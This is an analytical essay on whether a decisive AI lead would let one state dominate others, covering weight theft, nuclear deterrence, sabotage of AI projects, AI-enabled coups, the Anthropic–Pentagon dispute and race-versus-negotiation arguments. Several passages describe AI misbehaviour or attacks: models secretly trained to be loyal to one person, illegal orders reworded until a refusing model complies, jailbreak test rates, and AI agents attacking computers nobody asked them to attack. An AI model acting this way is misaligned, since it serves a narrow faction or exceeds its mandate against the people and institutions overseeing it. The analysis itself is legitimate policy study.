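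Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of how much AI speeds up any kind of science, and no sound way to project its effects. The views they quote range from two researchers' suggestion that AI might slow science down, by letting flawed theories survive longer, to the Microsoft head's goal of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25.

### Copying and stealing

Montesquieu thought no European king could keep a military advantage for long because the others would copy it. Some AI is even easier to copy than siege methods. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals the file has the model. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 essay by Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, also mentions distillation, in which developers train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one.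 Many companies publish their weights. The best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's index.

If China stole the best American model tomorrow, it would have enough computers to run only about a seventh as many copies as the United States could. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, so it is difficult if the leader keeps that model to itself. A government that wants a military advantage could do that, though a company that wants customers can't for long.

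Rivals can also discover a secret for themselves. Pruet and colleagues recall that British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a key, and kept it secret for years until others described it openly. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. But a four-year lead could be decisive in AI. If capability grew tenfold a year, the leader would be 10,000 times as capable as its rival. The United States also had very few bombs in 1945 and could not have used them to disarm the Soviet army.

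AI may also make technical secrets harder to keep. Pruet and colleagues point out that a good enough AI could in principle work out an algorithm or a trick of weapons physics without anyone stealing it. That could help a rival catch up. But the leader, with its better AI, would probably uncover more of its rivals' secrets than they would uncover of its own.

### A coalition of everyone else

If no single rival can catch up, several might do so together, but they would start far behind. Epoch AI estimates that all countries outside the United States, including China, together have 28 percent of the world's AI computing power. The United States has more than two and a half times as much, so in this one respect it would pass even Ranke's test of a great power. The coalition's real share would be smaller still, because American companies own many data centres abroad.

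The coalition's best option might be to cut off the supply of chips and the equipment to make them. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, a Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and South Korea makes most of the specialized memory. If all three refused to supply the United States, its lead would probably shrink within a few years. But Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea all depend on American protection, which is one reason such coalitions rarely form. China could try to stop the supply by blockading Taiwan, but Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of chips.

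Countries other than the two leaders have few good choices. Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026) finds that none of them can secure every part of the AI supply chain alone. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* suggests that they specialize in part of that chain, side with one of the leaders, pool their efforts, or buy AI from several countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* raises the possibility that independence is a "pipe dream" if the best AI keeps requiring enormous amounts of energy, money and computing power.

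Leicht and Ball (2026) are more hopeful in *The Race Worth Winning*. They think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in using advanced AI in their governments and economies. This could make a country much richer, but it would also give the AI's supplier more power over it. If French hospitals and tax offices ran on American models, an American president could seriously harm France without using military force.

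*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for siding with one superpower and hoping that it wins. The wager succeeds only if that superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a ruinous war. Even then, the ally would be in much the same position as Pettit's slave with a kindly master, because it would have no recourse if the superpower violated its sovereignty.

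### The Gulf War comparison

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made one of the best-known arguments that an AI lead would be decisive. He wrote that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). His historical example was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but an American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and more than 3,000 tanks.

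Aschenbrenner attributed this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be equally decisive. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, but six months, roughly the current American lead, would equal only five years. For six months to equal 25 years, technology would have to advance 50 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months might be enough if AI improved itself very rapidly.

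The comparison also leaves out how long it takes to turn a design into an army. The United States had spent years building the aircraft and training the crews it used in 1991, and it bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war. AI may design a better drone quickly, but a state would still have to manufacture it in large numbers. Aschenbrenner expected robots to build the factories quickly. Armed forces also have to learn to use new technology. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, made this point to Pruet and colleagues when he said that a feast is no use "if your jaw is wired shut".

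Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. The American victory is good evidence of what a technological lead can do to an army in open desert, but we can learn little from it about whether China or Russia could still deter an attack.

### Three hundred warheads

A weaker state can deter a much stronger one if it has a secure second strike, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. The weaker state only has to make the attacker expect to lose more than it could gain, and the prospect of losing one or two large cities is probably enough.

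Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overwhelm others with cyberattacks or drones, but nuclear-armed rivals could still retaliate. With a "strategic monopoly", even those rivals could not retaliate, so the leading state could do what it liked with them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so even subnuclear dominance would leave most countries with no means of their own to check the leading state.

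A strategic monopoly would require an extraordinarily reliable attack or defence. Suppose a state launches 300 warheads, and the leader stops each one with a probability of 99 percent. The chance that none arrives is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The leader would have about a 5 percent chance of escaping unharmed, and on average three warheads would hit. If it had a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each warhead, its chance of escaping unharmed would rise to 74 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of escaping, it would need about a 99.98 percent chance of stopping each one.

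The leading state could improve its chances of stopping every warhead by attacking first. If it destroyed 270 of its rival's 300 warheads before launch, a defence that stopped each warhead 99 percent of the time would stop all 30 others about 74 percent of the time. No sane government would accept a one-in-four chance of a nuclear explosion at home to win a dispute over tariffs, but it might if it thought its rival was about to attack anyway.

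These figures assume that each warhead succeeds or fails independently, which could badly mislead the weaker state. A cyberattack on its command system might prevent every launch at once. If the warheads all succeed or fail together, a 99 percent chance of stopping one is also a 99 percent chance of stopping all 300. AI that could disable a command network might therefore be more dangerous than AI that improved interceptors. But the leading state could not rehearse the whole attack, so it would have to risk its own cities on an untested plan.

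### Whether submarines and mobile missiles could stay hidden

Nuclear states protect many of their weapons by hiding them in submarines or moving them on trucks. Aschenbrenner thought better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, and that tiny drones could sneak up on an enemy's nuclear forces and sabotage them. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of a "transparent ocean" and of AI that can pinpoint mobile launchers.

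Pruet and colleagues give a more detailed example, in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century, and submarines designed to stay hidden for decades would face sensors their designers had not anticipated. Such sensors might detect the slight magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes. Superconducting sensors are very good at this but need extreme cold, which makes them hard to use at sea. AI is beginning to help scientists look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when the paper came out in February 2026.

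Physical limits make submarines hard to detect, even with better sensors. A hull's magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive can detect the same submarine only about twice as far away. Magnetic detectors now work at a range of roughly a kilometre, and the oceans are thousands of kilometres across. Natural magnetic noise also limits what any sensor can pick out. Sound travels much further under water than a magnetic disturbance does, but the sea is full of other noises. Navies can also make their submarines quieter or send out decoys that sound like them, and AI can help them hide submarines as well as find them.

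During the Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers, and coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties to hunt for the launchers. The US Air Force's own survey later found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed a single one. Sensors are far better now, so an equally bad result is unlikely. But the coalition controlled the sky over Iraq, and no one could count on doing that over China or Russia.

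An attacker has to find nearly all of the defender's nuclear weapons at about the same time, because a few surviving missiles are enough to retaliate. France always keeps at least one submarine at sea with sixteen nuclear missiles, and missing it would be catastrophic for the attacker. Large arsenals should therefore be safe for longer than small ones. An AI lead would probably endanger North Korea's deterrent well before Russia's, which includes thousands of warheads.

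A government that feared its weapons could be destroyed could also order its forces to launch as soon as they detected an attack. This would restore deterrence quickly and cheaply, without new technology, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war. The leading state might end up in more danger than before, even though no one intended to harm it.

### Attack before it is too late

A rival that expects to lose its deterrent may try to stop the leader's project first. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already restrains the most powerful states. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin by spying. It could then bribe insiders or hack into the project to sabotage a model's training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly attack the power supply or cooling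 system, and finally bomb the data centre or threaten something else the leader valued.

They argue that the leader could not protect itself well enough. No defence can reliably stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. A government seeking a monopoly would therefore have to assume that somebody would wreck its project.

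This depends on rivals knowing what the leader is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. A satellite can easily photograph a large data centre but can't show how good its models are. Pruet and colleagues warn that an important advance in a small data centre might be practically invisible from outside.

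The leader could also use its AI to make its computers harder to hack. The weaker side would then lose the milder forms of sabotage first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. This is a practical concern because hacking is one of the areas where Kimi K3, the best-known Chinese model, was furthest behind.

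Whether an attack makes sense depends on how suddenly the advantage would arrive, as Pruet and colleagues explain. Suppose a rival's leaders think that waiting carries a 30 percent risk of losing their independence, and that attacking carries a 20 percent risk of an equally disastrous war. If the attack would certainly stop the project, they should attack. If it would work only half the time, their total risk from attacking is

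0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.32

and waiting is slightly safer. If AI improves gradually, and the risk from waiting is only 5 percent, they should wait in either case. A leader that protects its data centres can thus make an attack less likely, but it also weakens one of the last outside checks on its power.

States in similar situations have sometimes held back and sometimes attacked. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, when it was vastly stronger than China, but did not attack. Japan attacked a much richer United States in 1941 because its leaders thought their position would only get worse. There are too few such cases to say what China would do, or what the United States would do if China were ahead.

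Katzke and Futerman think the case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes that superintelligence would bring a sudden leap in military power and overcome nuclear deterrence, and that governments are rational and understand the stakes. But if this is true, a rival has strong reason to attack before the project succeeds. It would hold back only if it did not understand the danger, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. They conclude that states would do better to agree not to build superintelligence, provided each could verify that the others were complying. Their argument does not show that superintelligence would have these effects. If progress is gradual, or nuclear-armed submarines stay hidden, rivals have less reason to attack, but the leader also has less to gain from racing.

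Good intentions would not help the leader much. Canada and Denmark could wait until American goodwill was in doubt to look for alternatives. A rival that relies on sabotage has to act before the lead is complete, so it may have to decide while the leader is still behaving well. A benign state that raced for a decisive lead could therefore end up at war over what its future governments might do with that lead.

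## Whether advanced AI would weaken the restraints inside a dominant state

If a state won a decisive lead in AI, everyone else would depend on whatever still restrained its government from within. Most of those restraints exist because a government needs soldiers and officials to carry out its orders, taxpayers to pay for them, and voters who will put up with the losses. In the United States, it also needs private companies, because they own the best AI. Judges and legislators can stop a government if they find out what it is doing. As AI takes over more work, a government might need fewer people and have less reason to listen to them.

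### Orders that people refuse

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. They wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the building in Moscow where Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, was holding out. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. But refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

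Suppose a coup needs twenty commanders, each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that all twenty obey is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

If a coup needs all twenty military units to obey an order, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of obeying, the coup has a 12 percent chance of success. If copies of a single AI model run all twenty units, they will probably all respond in the same way, which raises the chance to 90 percent. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent either, but they can still disagree.

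Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seized power in the past needed many helpers, and that AI could replace them. A head of government might openly order AI that obeys him personally. Someone involved in training a model might secretly make it loyal to himself. Or a small group might keep the best AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover and hack its opponents. They want developers to train AI not to help with coups, auditors to check models for hidden loyalties, and several independent groups to have access to the most capable systems.

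One objection is that rich, long-established democracies almost never have coups, but all the evidence for this comes from a time when coups needed human soldiers. Another objection is that a plotter would have to trust the AI not to take power for itself. That risk might deter a careful person, but the kings Hume described took a similar one when they hired foreign soldiers.

An army that kept people in charge of its weapons would be harder to use in a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect strong pressure against keeping people in charge, because countries that rely on people may fall behind countries that give AI more power. A state without rivals would not face that pressure and could keep human commanders even if they were slower. But it would probably have automated much of its army on the way to dominance. Kulveit and colleagues point out that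 rulers also have another reason to replace people with AI, because AI officials would not build their own power bases or defy orders out of conviction.

Surveillance also used to need a lot of people. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, for a population of about 16 million. At that rate the United States would need about 1.9 million. AI could read everyone's messages with a far smaller staff, so fewer people could tell journalists about the surveillance, as Edward Snowden did in 2013.

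### Machines that refuse

A developer could train military AI to refuse illegal orders and, before anyone relied on it, test it with thousands of simulated ones, which is more thorough than any test of a general could be. If such a model ran most of an army, a president who wanted to arrest the opposition could not simply replace a disobedient officer with a more obedient one, as the Chinese government did.

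But he could keep asking. Suppose the model refuses 99.9 percent of illegal orders, and the president's staff can reword one a thousand times. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Alerting a court whenever the model refused an order would help. But a government that controlled the model could retrain it to obey, so the safeguard would last only if people outside the president's control had to approve any change to the model.

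Some terrible orders are legal. AI that refused only illegal orders would have helped carry out the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans, which the Supreme Court upheld. Developers could train AI to refuse lawful orders they consider wrong, but they would then be overruling an elected government.

### Revenue without taxpayers

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower loss of control that could happen without a plot or a sudden leap in technology. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states treat their citizens fairly well partly because states need them. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources instead of taxes, can more easily ignore their citizens.

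In 2024 the US federal government got about 84 percent of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, and about 11 percent from taxes on company profits. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, the government would have more reason to please those companies than to educate its citizens.

In the milder version of this future, crime falls, public services improve and elections continue. Citizens still lose influence, because politicians rely on AI for advice that hardly anyone can check, and the police can predict and prevent protests. Pettit's objection to the kindly master would apply to such a state, even if it looked benign.

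Norway is a partial counterexample, because it gets a large share of its public revenue from oil and gas and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It was a democracy long before it found much oil in 1969, so it already had parties, courts and newspapers that could help secure the money for the public. Today's democracies would start with the same advantage. Few pensioners work or fight, but they do well in most democracies because they vote. Votes can therefore protect people whose labour the state no longer needs, as long as soldiers and officials respect election results.

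*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is doubtful. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output, by Kulveit and colleagues' own figures, so companies that put their customers out of work might have trouble paying for new data centres. Voters might also demand heavy taxes on AI while they still had the power to get them.

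AI could give taxpayers more control over military spending by making it easier to audit. The Pentagon failed all seven of its annual audits from 2018 to 2024, largely because it could not account for its property and spending. AI could review far more of its records than human auditors can, if the Pentagon handed them over.

### Wars without casualties

Caverley argued that voters put up with long wars when few soldiers die. Automated forces could cut a dominant state's military deaths almost to zero, which could weaken legal checks as well as public opposition. In 2011 the United States took part in bombing Libya for longer than the 60 days the War Powers Resolution allows without approval from Congress. The Obama administration argued that the limit did not apply, partly because American forces were in so little danger.

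People who risk their lives for a state can also demand something in return. In 1971, when Americans too young to vote were dying in Vietnam, the country amended its Constitution to lower the voting age to 18. A government that fought with machines would not face that kind of demand.

AI could make voters more aware of foreign deaths, for instance by comparing satellite images of a village before and after an attack. But it also produces convincing fakes, which give a government an easy way to dismiss real evidence. If photographs like those from Abu Ghraib appeared now, officials could claim they were AI-generated.

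### Whether cheap force ends overstretch

Cheaper armed forces would make a dominant state less prone to imperial overstretch, but they may also lead its government to use force more often.

Suppose a government has ten opportunities to intervene abroad. The least valuable is worth $10 billion to it, the next $20 billion, and so on up to $100 billion. The government takes every opportunity worth more than it costs.

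| Cost of each intervention | Number of interventions | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 4 | $240 billion |
| $50 billion | 5 | $250 billion |
| $40 billion | 6 | $240 billion |
| $15 billion | 9 | $135 billion |

Cutting the cost of force by a third saves the government nothing, because it intervenes 50% more often. Cutting the cost by three-quarters saves it $105 billion, but it intervenes in nine places instead of four. Every cut increases the danger to other countries, while the danger to the state falls only if force becomes much cheaper. The government also counts only its own costs, so it may intervene where the harm to foreigners is far greater than its gain.

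Cheaper bombing alone would probably not make conquest cheap, because the insurgencies made the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan so expensive. AI would have to police and administer a hostile population. A government with AI that could police Baghdad could also use it in Chicago, so the technology that saved the state from overstretch might endanger its citizens' liberty.

Expense and the risk of losing soldiers also discourage wars that would help people. In October 1993 the United States lost 18 soldiers in a battle in Somalia. Six months later it stayed out of Rwanda, where the genocide killed at least half a million people. A benign government with cheap, accurate robots might have stopped the killing. Good and bad governments both use less force when it is expensive or puts their soldiers at risk, so reducing the expense and risk makes it matter more who is in charge.

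### Two conditions in a contract

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025. A few months later the Pentagon asked it to drop its restrictions on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

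On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing business with it.

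Hegseth objected to giving a supplier a veto over the armed forces. His objection had some merit, because Anthropic is unelected and another company might attach worse conditions. Anthropic itself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The restriction was also a weak check. It existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce it by technical means nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The government could also turn to other suppliers, but it found Anthropic hard to do without. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Claude was supporting American operations in Iran when the Pentagon imposed the label, and by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model. A company has some power over a government that needs its technology, and more if no competitor can match it.

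The Pentagon asked only for permission to do whatever was lawful, so none of this shows that it planned mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute is also an imperfect guide to how a state with a decisive lead would act. A government at war, with China not far behind in AI, may be less patient with a supplier than a government with nothing to fear. It may also be more careful to keep a supplier it needs.

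### What judges can find out

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two laws, and the courts disagreed. In August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The case against Anthropic grew much weaker once a judge could examine the evidence. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, mostly about the risk that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after the Pentagon installed it. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind.

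The appeals court in Washington upheld the other ban in September by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not allow the government to blacklist a company for being open about its restrictions.

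The majority's reasoning is a problem for those who hope AI will refuse improper orders, because a government that can treat such refusals as a defect can lawfully buy a more obedient model instead. The ruling may not stand. Anthropic asked the full court in October to reconsider it, and Morse thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

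Judges may also defer to the government because they find AI hard to understand. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. A court can question an official under oath about why he made a decision, but an AI model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong.

Courts can be slow to correct a government that relies on software. For years the Dutch tax authority, guided partly by an algorithm that scored people for risk, wrongly accused more than 20,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and judges often sided with it. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in 2021. AI might have helped the parents write better appeals, or helped a judge notice that thousands had the same complaint.

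AI can also keep better records than officials do. The Pentagon's version of Claude scores the risk of every request it receives, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. If judges or a congressional committee could see those scores, they might learn of an abuse within days, without waiting for a leak.

### Three weeks in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order providing for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would share new AI models with the government. The order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, but the company considered those bypasses minor. The government published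 neither the Commerce Department's instruction nor the reasons for it.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that the department relied on a 2018 export law. The department often uses that law to send companies private letters restricting chip sales to China, but it had never sent one with such broad effects. Earlier in June, another Just Security article predicted that the courts would immediately block any compulsory licensing without a plausible basis in statute. An existing export law gave the government at least an argument that it had such a basis.

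Courts would also have had to act quickly. The department lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic agreed to some security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. In the Pentagon case, the appeals court had taken four weeks just to deny Anthropic's emergency request to suspend the ban, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

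At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners on 26 June, and it waited for approval in July before launching it broadly. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to compulsory licensing without a vote in Congress. It describes a hypothetical administration that gives its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies the opposition the same access.

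That example is hypothetical, and the June order is not evidence that the government abused its power. Even the Center for American Progress, a severe critic of the administration, concedes that the order may have been legitimate. Mythos had proved remarkably good at hacking computers, and people who fear AI companies more than they fear governments could see its withdrawal as a domestic check that worked.

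The secrecy is harder to defend, because voters and legislators cannot judge rules they have not seen. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing to obtain information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Several senators have written to the administration asking for details.

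The June order applied specifically to foreigners, wherever they lived, and unlike Americans who disliked it, they could not complain to those senators. The order made no exception for citizens of allied countries and even covered Anthropic's foreign employees, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

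## The argument that a democratic lead in AI is the lesser danger

A German or a Korean who lost access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026 might still prefer an American lead in AI to a Chinese one. People who want the United States to lead can accept most of what Waltz wrote about unbalanced power and argue that the alternatives are worse, without having to show that an American lead would be safe.

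The strongest version of the argument starts from the claim that somebody will lead, because no treaty could reliably stop every country from building advanced AI. If a democracy holds back, a dictatorship may lead instead, and a dictatorship has no free press, independent courts or real elections to restrain it. If neither gets clearly ahead, both may rush out unsafe systems or go to war.

### An eternal 1991

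The American columnist Charles Krauthammer made a similar case in "The Unipolar Moment" (1990/91), as the Soviet Union was falling apart. He thought the alternative to American dominance was chaos, not a stable balance. He most feared small hostile states with weapons of mass destruction, and thought only the United States was strong enough to disarm them. American leaders used much the same reasoning before they invaded Iraq in 2003. But Krauthammer expected American dominance to be temporary, with other powers catching up in perhaps a generation.

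In 2024 Aschenbrenner applied the argument to AI. He thought that a country two months ahead of its rival would not dare to slow down if it hit a safety problem, whereas a country two years ahead could spend six months making sure its systems were under control. He had little faith in a treaty between equals, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly resuming work. He wanted the United States to get ahead first and then offer China a deal in which the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept limits on its own AI.

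In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips and restrict its adversaries' access to them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries preferred to stop competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991". A permanent lead is riskier to want than the temporary "unipolar moment" Krauthammer described, because a leader that expects to lose its lead has some reason to treat others well in the meantime.

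Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It says the competition has no finish line, so it does not promise a decisive lead. But if capability grew tenfold a year, a country 12 to 24 months ahead would have AI 10 to 100 times as capable as its rival's. The paper also expresses hope that the lead will keep growing.

Anthropic gives two main reasons. The first is that dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI may free them from that need. The second is that a close race would pressure companies to release models before testing them properly. Chinese developers already seem less careful, at least in public. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In an American government test that used a common way to bypass safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94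 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

These figures do not show that a bigger American lead would make American companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacking computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He adds that less serious incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. American models were then about six months ahead of Chinese ones. American companies also race one another, and a national lead does not stop that.

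Amodei now wants AI companies to slow down, but only by as much as the American lead over China allows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his November essay, he rejects a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants a law that would, among other things, make companies wait before using a new model to build its successor. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. If each wait delayed American progress by its full length and China never waited, two 90-day waits or three 60-day waits would use up a six-month lead. The real delay would probably be shorter, because people could keep working on the next model during each wait.

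The US government also worries about China getting ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

### A third outcome

In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, roughly where they are now, yet the paper calls this an "authoritarian triumph". ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of holding its beliefs like a religion, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the race story serves the companies that tell it. Anthropic would gain from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors. It could still be right, but its two scenarios leave out a future in which neither country can overpower the other and both accept that.

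That future could come about in several ways. The two countries might lead in different areas, as Kahl expects. AI might advance too slowly for any lead to become decisive. Or governments might agree to postpone superintelligence, perhaps for decades, although that would delay its benefits and give inspectors powers that a government could misuse.

Suppose an American official must choose between racing for a decisive lead and negotiating limits with China. The numbers below are invented, and "disaster" means a lasting tyranny, a catastrophic war or AI that nobody can control.

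| Outcome | Chance that it leads to disaster | Chance of this outcome if the US races | Chance of this outcome if the US negotiates |
|---|---|---|---|
| American decisive lead | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Chinese decisive lead | 50% | 10% | 15% |
| No decisive lead | 20% | 30% | 75% |

The total chance of disaster is

racing: 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.17

negotiating: 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.235

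On these estimates, the official should race however dangerous a Chinese lead would be. Even if a Chinese lead carried no risk, racing would still be safer, with a 12 percent risk compared with 16 percent for not racing. The choice in this example depends more on whether an American lead is safer than no decisive lead, though advocates of an American lead spend much of their effort on the dangers of a Chinese one.

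The ranking reverses if the chance that an American lead ends in disaster is above 23 percent rather than 10. A risk of 0.75 percent a year adds up to 23 percent over 35 years, so the higher figure is less pessimistic about a democracy than it might sound. The risks of rivalry also add up, so the official would have to compare the two over the same period. Rivalries sometimes end, as the Cold War did, whereas a state with a decisive lead might never have to give it up.

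Racing also looks worse if it could cause a war before anyone wins. Under the original estimates, negotiating becomes safer if racing adds about an 8 percent risk of war.

A Chinese official could swap the countries' names in the table and also decide to race, but the two countries cannot both have a 60 percent chance of winning a decisive lead.

### A closing window

Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks such an advantage could make China believe its chance to act is running out. He cites a 2025 warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if they believed American companies were close to AI with general human abilities.

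The danger also depends on what Americans plan to do with the lead. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, praises Amodei's 2024 strategy because it could help Chinese people get around censorship and bring about democratic reforms. Many Chinese people might welcome that, but the Communist Party would have good reason to fear an American lead even if it were sure nobody would invade.

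In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will never agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", their term for holding China back, to get a deal that binds both countries. Anthropic also thinks talks go best when the United States is far ahead. A lead gives the United States something to bargain with, but the further ahead it gets, the less it needs a deal and the harder it is for China to believe that future presidents would honour one.

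Aschenbrenner models his deal on the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, which he thinks rests on American power. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated that system's central treaty in the 1960s, when each could destroy the other. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent, because only the United States had the bomb then. The United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

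### Who could stop a breach

Ikenberry thought a victor could reassure weaker states by tying itself to them through institutions. A state with a decisive lead in AI could try this, but the ties would protect weaker states only if somebody could stop it from breaking them.

A leading democracy could share control with its allies. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States promised not to use atomic bombs without British consent. In 1946, Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from most American nuclear research, and in 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent. A stronger arrangement covered the American Thor missiles that Britain hosted from 1958 to 1963, which crews could launch only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key.

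Allies could hold part of the code needed to unlock an AI model. That might stop an unauthorized use, but a government with the computers on its own soil could train another model. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have more power over the United States because it needs their chips and equipment. They would lose that power if American AI helped the United States make its own chips and equipment.

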